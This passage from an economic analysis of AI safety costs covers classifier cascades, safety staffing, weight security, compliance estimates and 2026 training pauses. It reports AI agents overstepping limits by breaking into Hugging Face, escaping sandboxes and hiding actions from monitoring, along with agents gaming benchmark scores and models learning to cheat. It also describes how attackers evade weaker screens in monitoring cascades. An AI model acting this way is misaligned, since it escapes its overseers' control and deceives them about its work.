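Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe can also fail when inputs change. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A standard design trained on short inputs missed about 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long inputs. Training on long inputs solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. The team avoided that expense by developing new designs, some of them through an automated search. It also trained each design from 100 random starting points and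 kept the best result. After this work, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

A developer can instead pay more per query to save development work. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, and the developer must retrain them when its rules change. OpenAI also uses a model that takes the written rules as input and reasons about each case, so staff can change the rules without retraining it. This takes more compute, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. For a developer with little traffic, the reasoning approach may be cheaper overall, especially since OpenAI gives away a version of its model.

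A startup that rents a model from a supplier normally has no access to the model's activations, so it cannot fit its own probes and must rely on the supplier's or add a separate classifier. An open-weight developer can fit a probe, but it cannot make people who download the model run the probe.

### A break-even volume

Suppose a developer can choose between a simple classifier and a cascade with a probe. The cascade costs ΔF more to develop and ΔM more for each release, but saves Δv on each query. With r releases a year, it pays for itself at a yearly volume of

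Q* = (ΔF + r × ΔM) / Δv

The development costs in this example are invented. The simple classifier costs $0.5 million a year to develop and maintain, and adds 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The cascade costs $2.5 million a year plus $250,000 per release, and adds 0.8%. If serving a query costs one cent, the cascade saves 0.229 cents per query compared with the simple classifier. For a developer with one release a year, the cascade breaks even at about 980 million queries a year, or 2.7 million a day.

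If the two hypothetical laboratories from the first section each spend 40% of their revenue on running their models, they are on opposite sides of that line. As before, the small one releases one model a year and the large one releases ten.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20m | $20,000m |
| Cost of running models | $8m | $8,000m |
| Yearly cost of the simple classifier | $2.4m | $1,896.5m |
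| Yearly cost of the cascade with a probe | $2.8m | $69m |
| Cheaper option as a share of revenue | 12% | 0.3% |

If only the simple classifier existed, the laboratories would spend similar shares of their revenue on it, 12% and 9.5%. Once the cascade is available, the large laboratory's share falls to 0.3%, while the small one's stays the same. The small laboratory's own costs have not changed, but it now pays about 23% more than its competitor to serve and check the same query. Because this is a difference in marginal cost, it can affect prices directly. A technical advance that makes safety cheaper can therefore widen the cost gap between small and large developers.

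A cascade of two ordinary classifiers, without a probe, may be a better choice for the small laboratory than either of these. It would add about 6.6% to running costs by the estimate above. If it cost $1 million a year to develop, the total would be about $1.5 million, or 7.6% of revenue. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published their methods, so the small laboratory can avoid repeating some of their failed experiments. If its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the laboratory doesn't need this kind of classifier.

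### Reserving expensive checks for dangerous actions

Expensive safety measures add much less to a developer's total cost if the developer reserves them for the most dangerous actions. In the earlier example, spending a hundred times as much on the most dangerous 0.1% of actions added only about 10% to the total. The extra money might pay for a slower, more carefully vetted model or for checks by several other models. Some customers might choose to pay for this themselves when they have critical work to do. People often object that a developer that pays for expensive safety measures will lose customers to one that doesn't, but this assumes that the developer pays the extra cost on every action.

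The developer still has to know which actions are dangerous. One solution is to confine dangerous steps to a few parts of the work, much as a company lets only a few employees use its bank account. This suits AI agents working inside a company, where managers know which systems are sensitive. In a public chatbot, any message could be dangerous, so the developer needs a cheap way to screen them all.

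Existing screens flag far more than 0.1% of traffic. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% to the main classifier, but the whole system refuses only 0.05%, so the main classifier examines about 110 exchanges for every refusal. If that 5.5% of traffic cost a hundred times as much to process, the total cost would rise by about 545%. To keep the increase below 10%, each check could cost at most about 1.8 times as much as a normal query. A much more expensive check would need another screen before it to reduce the traffic it receives.

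Missed attacks are a more serious problem, because the main classifier never examines requests that the screen judges safe. If a screen finds 90% of dangerous requests and the main classifier catches 99% of those, the system catches about 89%. Spending more on the main classifier could raise this to 90% at most. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may need to fool only the weaker model. The developer can make the screen more sensitive, but this raises f and reduces the saving.

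The evidence on how well probes can do this job is mixed. Human attackers who could adapt to Anthropic's final system found only one serious weakness. But the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 42% of one set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had set its threshold mainly to avoid false alarms, and a screen in a cascade could use a lower one. But they also found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

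The subject matter may explain part of the difference. Harmful requests about hacking closely resemble ordinary security work, while few ordinary customers ask about making nerve agents. A cascade is therefore likely to save less on hacking, because the screen must either pass more traffic to the next stage or miss more attacks.

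## Safety staff, security and documentation: the minimum programme and its price

A developer with little traffic pays little to run a classifier, but some safety work has a minimum size. Even a small company needs a specialist in each kind of danger, someone to answer alarms at night, secure storage for the model's weights and a written policy. This minimum is the main reason to expect F, the fixed programme, to weigh more heavily on small developers.

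### The smallest useful team

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that most companies with a published safety framework monitor two to four kinds of catastrophic risk. These typically include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the AI. Expertise rarely carries over between them, since someone who can judge whether a model would help to grow a virus usually can't judge whether it could hack a bank. OpenAI has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A reasonable minimum is two specialists per area, or six for a company monitoring three areas, because a lone specialist has nobody to check their work or cover their holidays.

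Incident response also has a minimum cost. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asks whether each has an emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for leave. Few small developers need this, because engineers who are already on call for outages can also respond to safety alarms. The extra cost is then mostly training and drills.

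This estimate assumes a team of ten: six specialists, three security engineers and one person for policy and regulators. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a cost estimate by a policy nonprofit, uses San Francisco pay of €424,906 for a research scientist who attacks models and €200,000 for operations and legal staff. With the specialists at the higher rate and the other four at the lower, the team costs about €3.35 million a year. European salaries are usually a third to a half of San Francisco's, which would reduce the cost to between €1.1 million and €1.7 million.

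A small developer can get below this minimum by hiring people by the day. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluator costs $3,000 a day. About 150 days at that rate cost as much as a research scientist's annual salary, so hiring an evaluator is cheaper for any risk area that needs fewer days a year. But the evaluator may be working for someone else when an incident happens.

### How many people developers employ

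OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they employ on safety. She asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 staff (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

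The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, but it probably missed staff whose profiles don't mention safety. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff was much too low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected, but none of the three offered a better number.

If ten people is the minimum and 3.4% the usual share above it, then

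safety staff = max(10, 0.034 × total staff)

The two terms are equal at about 295 employees. MiniMax, with 385, would need 13 safety staff under this rule, so the minimum would no longer affect it. The minimum would be a crushing burden for the startup with twenty employees. The 3.4% is only the share of staff that four rich companies appear to assign to safety, and it doesn't show what share would be enough.

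In a Future of Life Institute survey of developers, Z.ai, a less well-funded Chinese company, reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center. The centre works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their safety teams but did not give their sizes. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a larger company does not necessarily have a larger safety team.

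A small developer with enough money may still struggle to hire safety specialists. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted about 620 full-time technical safety staff in the field in 2025. If fifty small developers each wanted six specialists, they would need 300, almost half the total. The largest laboratories compete to hire the same people.

### Protecting the model's weights

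Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or usage rules. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security, each matched to a stronger attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state agencies. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

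The cost of security therefore rises in steps. Any developer that keeps its model weights private needs the basic precautions of an ordinary software company, but it needs higher levels of security only once its model is worth a serious attacker's effort. A model a year behind the frontier may be no better than one that anybody can download, in which case a state has little reason to steal it.

The price of each step is mostly unknown. The Future of Life Institute does not grade spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at level two or three. It suggests that level five could take five years of research and massive investment, but gives no sum. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level. If such a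 programme is necessary, even the largest developers could not treat level five as an ordinary business expense.

Within a given level, much of the cost is fixed, since the same locked-down storage can hold ten models as easily as one. But a company that serves its model from many data centres has more places to defend than one with a single rented cluster, and more people who know how the model works. A RAND report on protecting that know-how notes that it is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' heads. For security, the large laboratory's F is therefore probably larger than the small one's, as in the second version of the two-laboratory example.

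### Written frameworks and their ratings

A safety framework is the cheapest part of the minimum programme. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including small ones such as the coding startup Magic. Stelling and colleagues read all twelve, more than 100 pages in total. Writing a framework probably takes weeks of staff time, which costs much less than doing what it promises.

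Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded six subjects, including frameworks, using evidence up to June 2026.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute's framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
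| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – |
| Magic | 11% | – |
| Naver | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− |
| Z.ai | – | D− |
| DeepSeek | – | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

Both small companies and some of the world's richest score poorly. Magic and Cohere are near the bottom, as one would expect if small companies cannot afford the work, but Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA score only 16% to 18%. On identifying risks, Microsoft gets 7%, the same as Cohere. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scores higher than Google DeepMind, but SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework. This may be a conflict of interest, though it may also show that a few weeks of outside help can raise a score substantially.

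Companies could earn some of the missing marks at almost no cost. One criterion is for explaining why a company's framework leaves out certain risks. This takes a paragraph or two, yet only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

A lack of money also does not explain why some companies have no framework. According to METR, sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined them later. Stelling and colleagues list six of these companies that had not done so, including Mistral, Z.ai (under its former name, Zhipu AI) and MiniMax. MiniMax ended 2025 with more than $1 billion in cash, enough to pay somebody to write a framework.

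A low score doesn't prove that a company is unwilling to do the work. A company may do more than it publishes, and Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises can expose it to legal liability. It may also need to do less safety work. Cohere leaves out the risk of models copying themselves because it considers the research immature, which is easier to defend for a company whose models are well behind the frontier. Both sets of ratings apply the same standard to companies of every size. Nobody can test whether cost is the obstacle while budgets are secret, because that would require comparing companies with similar models and different budgets.

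### The Future Society's estimate

In late 2023, while European lawmakers were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, The Future Society estimated what the strictest draft would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. The estimate is old, but it is the clearest published breakdown of such costs.

| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €644,042 |
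| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7m | €234.5m | €1,992.5m |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

(The internal figure for 10^25 FLOP and the totals come from arithmetic on The Future Society's assumptions. The shares match its own if compliance counts as part of the total investment.)

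The Future Society estimates the cost of internal evaluation as the pay of two research scientists and three operations or legal staff. It assumes they work for three months on the smallest model, and adds a third to that time for every tenfold increase in compute.

External evaluation has a flat fee of €30,000 plus the time of outside experts and the staff who help them. Some models fail and need a second evaluation. The published figures fit the formula

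E = (1 + p) × (€30,000 + €61,965 × m)

where p is the chance of failing the first time and m is the length of the evaluation in months. For the smallest model p is 10% and m is one month. For the largest p is 90% and m is three months, because The Future Society expects cutting-edge models to need closer scrutiny and to fail more often. Longer evaluations multiply the cost by 2.3 and more frequent failures by 1.7, which together make the fourfold rise.

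The last item comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the Act, which put technical documentation for a high-risk AI system at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system (the company's written procedures for checking its own work) at about €330,000. The Future Society applied the upper total of €360,000 to every model, reasoning that general-purpose models are more complicated but that the draft's requirements for them were lighter.

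Between the smallest and largest models, the total rises about 1.7 times while investment rises about 33 times. Safety spending grows with roughly the 0.12 power of training compute. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, an exponent of zero means that every developer needs the same amount of safety work, so The Future Society's assumption is very close to that case. The Future Society did not measure this relationship, so the falling share of investment spent on safety follows from its assumption, just as the startup's heavier burden does in Wu and Liu's simulation.

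### Changing the assumptions

The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible and recommended stricter rules for models of 10^24 FLOP. That conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that a developer spends €41.4 million on labour, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, whatever the size of the model. The assumption hardly matters at 10^26 FLOP, where labour is only 2% of the investment, but labour is 68% at 10^24 FLOP. At that smaller size, a developer with a tenth of those labour costs would spend about 3.4% of its investment on compliance instead of 1.34%.

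The estimate also includes three months' pay for the evaluation team. A laboratory with four releases a year can keep the same five people busy all year and charge a quarter of their pay to each model. A laboratory with one release has to either employ them for the other nine months or find people who will take a short contract. The Future Society assumes that developers buy their chips, because in 2023 cloud companies often couldn't supply enough for the largest training runs, but a small developer today might rent them. The next table changes these assumptions one after another for a model of 10^24 FLOP, and each row keeps the changes above it.

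| Assumption | Compliance cost | Other spending on the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's figures | €0.82m | €60.7m | 1.3% |
| One-tenth of the labour cost | €0.82m | €23.4m | 3.4% |
| Evaluation team employed all year | €1.91m | €23.4m | 7.5% |
| Computing hardware rented for a fifth of its purchase price | €1.91m | €8.1m | 19% |

The last row probably overstates the share. A developer that spends this little is unlikely to pay San Francisco salaries, and halving the evaluation team's pay lowers the share to about 13%. It could also hire two consultants for the three months at $3,000 a day each, which would cost about €350,000, compared with €850,000 to employ two research scientists all year. But a share of around 10%, which is no longer negligible, is quite possible for a small laboratory.

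Quality management widens the gap further. One system can cover all of a company's models, but The Future Society counts the full €330,000 cost towards each model. Including €30,000 for each model's own documentation, a developer with ten releases a year would pay about €63,000 per model, while a developer with one release would pay €360,000.

The estimate's omissions matter more than any of this. It counts only the work the draft law would have added to developers' existing red-teaming. OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teaming programmes in 2023, but a new company may have to start one. The estimate also excludes the cost of weight security, incident response and classifiers. Three security engineers at €200,000 each would raise the smallest model's compliance bill by 73%. At the average pay of The Future Society's five-person team, the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would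 cost about €34.5 million a year, or 24 times the compliance bill for the largest model.

Lawmakers then changed the text, so nobody had to comply with the version whose costs The Future Society estimated. Its figures are best read as what one moderate set of duties would cost a company that already has a safety team.

### What one startup paid

Wu and Liu reach the opposite conclusion from almost the same assumption. In their simulation, tripling the $200,000 fixed cost pushed the startup into loss and barely affected the larger firm. All of their results follow from one line:

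margin = 23% − F / revenue

A firm therefore breaks even when its revenue is F divided by 0.23, which is about $870,000 for the original fixed cost and $2.6 million for the tripled one. The startup has revenue of $2 million, so tripling the fixed cost turns its profit into a loss. The "tech giant" has revenue of $20 million, about a quarter of MiniMax's in 2025, so the simulation compares a tiny company with a small one. With a fixed programme costing $5 million, the break-even revenue would be $21.7 million, and the "tech giant" would also lose money.

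The Future Society divides a nearly fixed cost by tens or hundreds of millions of euros, while Wu and Liu divide theirs by $2 million. The two estimates differ far more in the size of the company than in the cost of the work.

Wu and Liu's evidence from PerceptIn, their driverless-vehicle company, is more informative because the company actually spent the money. China had no testing rules yet, so PerceptIn designed its own tests and spent $25,000 a month on a test site, or $300,000 in a year. A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but each answer led to more questions, and the plan took 400 days and $200,000. In Japan, PerceptIn spent $500,000 over two years on promotion and other preparation to win the government's confidence.

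These three bills average $333,000, close to the $344,000 that Wu and Liu report for an average deployment. It is debatable whether the marketing campaign in the Japanese case counts as compliance. Without that case, the average falls to $250,000, or 1.7 times the cost of research and development instead of 2.3. Officials also inspect driverless vehicles place by place because the vehicles can hit people, whereas a company that offers a chatbot over the internet doesn't negotiate with each city.

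The European case does show AI developers that a cost estimate made before regulators start asking questions can be far too low. PerceptIn's bill was 20 times its budget. If The Future Society's estimate for the smallest model were wrong by the same factor, compliance would take 21% of the total instead of 1.34%. That is an extreme case, but The Future Society's estimate allows for little beyond the chance of one failed evaluation.

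Wu and Liu also argue that the European impact study was too optimistic. The study estimated that an AI product costing €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year in compliance. That is 17.2% of the development cost, although Wu and Liu give 17.6%. The €29,277 cannot include the full price of a new quality management system, which at €330,000 would cost almost twice as much as developing the product. The 17% figure may be about right for a company that already has such a system, but a startup building its first high-risk product could face a bill closer to PerceptIn's.

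### Official hours and simulated hours

Regulators usually estimate the burden of paperwork in hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares three official estimates with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Rinehart asked each chatbot to answer as a compliance officer and estimate how long the first year's work would take.

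| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California risk assessments for personal data | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

The first row concerns frontier developers. The US Commerce Department expected its rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across the companies it covered, which might number up to 15. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If the rule covered only five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, which is close to Claude's answer.

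At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. Even the higher sum is only 0.6% of revenue for a laboratory earning $20 million. The chief executive of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which would be 3% to 4% of that revenue. Several trade associations also told the department that its estimate was too low.

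Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden, but his evidence is weak. The chatbots' estimates were not based on doing or observing the work, and those for the federal rule differ by a factor of four. ChatGPT's first-year estimate was below the official one for the federal rule, and mostly below it for automated decisions. The models may also have been trained on the industry complaints that Rinehart cites. Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic". His criticism of the official numbers is better founded, because agencies often rely on an analyst's judgement and rarely check the result afterwards.

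California's economists assumed that every business would use its own staff, at an average of $56.40 an hour, so a 120-hour risk assessment would cost $6,768. A small business may have nobody suitable and need a consultant. At $148 an hour, a market rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same assessment would cost $17,760, or 2.6 times as much.

The official and simulated figures also differ on how much of the work recurs each year. California's economists expected later risk assessments to take 15% to 30% of the first year's effort, or 18 to 36 hours. The simulated estimates from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240 hours, about 40% of their first-year figures. Over five years, the official estimate totals 192 to 264 hours, and the simulated estimates total 1,000 to 1,540 hours.

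## Whether safety costs fall from one release to the next

California's economists expected a company's second risk assessment to take far less work than its first. Safety work on AI models could also get cheaper with practice, because a developer can reuse its tools and learn from its early mistakes. But a new model is usually more capable than the last, so it may need safeguards that its predecessor did not.

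The answer also depends on whether we count the yearly bill, safety's share of development spending, or the days that safety work adds before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, estimates that development costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. If a leading laboratory's development costs grow at that rate while its safety spending doubles each year, safety's share falls to 57% of its original level (2 / 3.5) after one year. After two years, the safety bill is four times as large, but its share has fallen to about a third of the original level. A small competitor that had to do the same work on an unchanged budget would see safety's share quadruple over those two years.

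Delay can change independently of both. Two weeks of testing takes up about 4% of the time between releases for a developer that releases one model a year, and 15% for one that releases a model every three months. Frequent releases also raise yearly costs. If automation halves the cost per release but the developer releases three times as many models, the developer spends 50% more per year.

### Savings from automation

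Developers already reuse much of their safety work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it retests each new model against the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. It had also used automated red-teaming to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6, the model before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not say how many hours this saved.

Anthropic has published better evidence on labour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could train a model out of each of ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

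For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agent shared the result with the others and tried again. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and another copy of Claude checked their code for both. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

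For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods from the search also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Comparing the agents with the average human also exaggerates their lead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20% on average, but Anthropic says the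 agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents' main advantage was the low cost of each attempt. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees and a human researcher costs $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6.40 per method, while an idea that took a human eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the chips used for training. At an assumed $3 an hour, 150 half-hour training runs would add $225, bringing the cost of the whole search to about that of one day of a researcher's time. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic experiment cost $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour, but the task was different and the total may include costs that the $4 omits.

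These prices depend on already having a good test for the problem. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks, and warn that each model needs its own selection as tasks become too easy. Automation therefore makes remedies cheaper but does not remove the cost of replacing outdated tests. The method also suits problems that show up quickly, because a developer cannot try 150 remedies in a weekend if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days.

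Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This best solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio appears to count training examples, so it is little guide to savings in money or staff time. The production procedure also has to deal with far more than ten failures, and the agent optimised its score on the same kind of audit that Anthropic used for the final comparison.

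Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that even if the AI agents are not sabotaging the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned a model. They worry most about tasks where people struggle to judge whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with clear scores, so their results do not show whether automation would save money on harder research.

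Even when scores are clear, somebody has to check the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score.

Automated checks can also create more work for people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's difficulties with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic had software to check its training environments (the tasks and rewards) for flaws that would let a model cheat. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to decide every flagged case. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer.

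### Shorter testing periods

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI credited more efficient procedures, including automated tests. Testing can take less time and be just as thorough if a developer runs a thousand attempts at once instead of one after another, but it can also take less time because testers skip the difficult parts.

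To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how much work the testers did in that time. If the number of attempts, the compute allowed for each and the hours spent on elicitation stayed the same while the calendar time fell, the developer became more efficient. Expert review needs a closer look because it is harder to speed up with more machines. If experts once spent 400 hours reading a model's attempts and now spend 40, the developer should be able to show what replaced the other 360.

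A developer could check this more directly by planting known faults in some models and testing them with both the old, longer procedure and the new, shorter one. If the old procedure finds 18 of 20 faults and the new one finds 17, the developer has lost little. If the new one finds nine, most of the saving came from testing less thoroughly. The developer could repeat this check every year or so without delaying its releases.

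Problems that outsiders find later provide weaker evidence, but this evidence is easier to obtain. In 2026, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's own checks had missed these flaws, but only a similar review from before testing sped up could show whether the faster testing was to blame.

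### The interruptions of 2026

In 2026, safety problems and precautions held up the leading developers for weeks at a time, mostly during training. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests at an outside partner. The descriptions of interruptions below come mainly from Anthropic's account and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

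| Developer | Interruption | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reversed part of Claude Mythos Preview's training, February | 3 days of training | Model had learned to cheat |
| Anthropic | Froze changes to training environments, April | About a month | Faulty environments |
| Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, from April | Mostly until early summer | Prevention |
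| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Held back its largest training run | Until August 28 | Break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models, September | Until October 1 | Model reached the internet |
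| Anthropic | Postponed training its next model, November | At least six weeks | Prevention |

Some of these were costs of prevention and others were costs of failure. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would have needed the work if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic moved its engineers in April as a preventive step, months before it disclosed the break-ins, because Mythos had become worth stealing and Anthropic's own use of AI agents was growing quickly. Pausing external hacking evaluations after the break-ins was a cost of failure, although the safeguards Anthropic added may prevent another break-in.

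OpenAI's largest training run is harder to classify. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which would have called for stronger safeguards even without the Hugging Face break-in, so those safeguards were a step cost.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was potentially the most expensive of these events, because a developer that never releases a model can lose all the money it spent on work it can't reuse. OpenAI halted the rollout on September 28 over unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI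 therefore had new tests and improved training methods for GPT-6.1 Astra, but still could not release it on time.

OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays" but doesn't give a sum. A rough calculation suggests that the delays cost more than the labour. If Anthropic's 150 engineers cost $300,000 a year each (an assumed figure) and were away from their usual work for three months, their labour cost about $11 million. Suppose the large laboratory in the earlier example expects a new model to add 10% to its annual revenue of $20 billion. A two-week delay would postpone about $77 million of sales, and a six-week delay about $230 million. The true loss would be smaller, because only part of the sales revenue is profit and a developer can use its staff and chips for other work during the delay.

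Some of the new costs continue after the pause ends. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Anthropic had been cutting the compute needed to check customers' messages, but monitoring a developer's own agents is largely an additional cost.

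The monitoring seems to catch problems quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system caught a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

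If the large laboratory spent $200 million a year on the inference it monitors (again an assumption), the monitoring would cost $40 million a year. It would pay for itself by preventing about one two-week pause every two years, even without counting the harm to other companies. But in September OpenAI paused training even though the monitor worked, so early detection may protect outsiders more reliably than it protects the developer's schedule.

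### Developments since October

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but both companies have since taken on further costs. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic produced four such models a year, the 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this work for 56 days a year, and the longer wait for 240 to 360. The company can still use its older models, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

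Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He said the pause had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If each fix took an engineer one hour, the fixes would take one person about ten years. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore raise repair costs for several releases before lowering them.

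The company also disclosed in its stock-market filing that it had paused pretraining for more than a month to improve protection against theft. This may be the same delay. The company warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic has since also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

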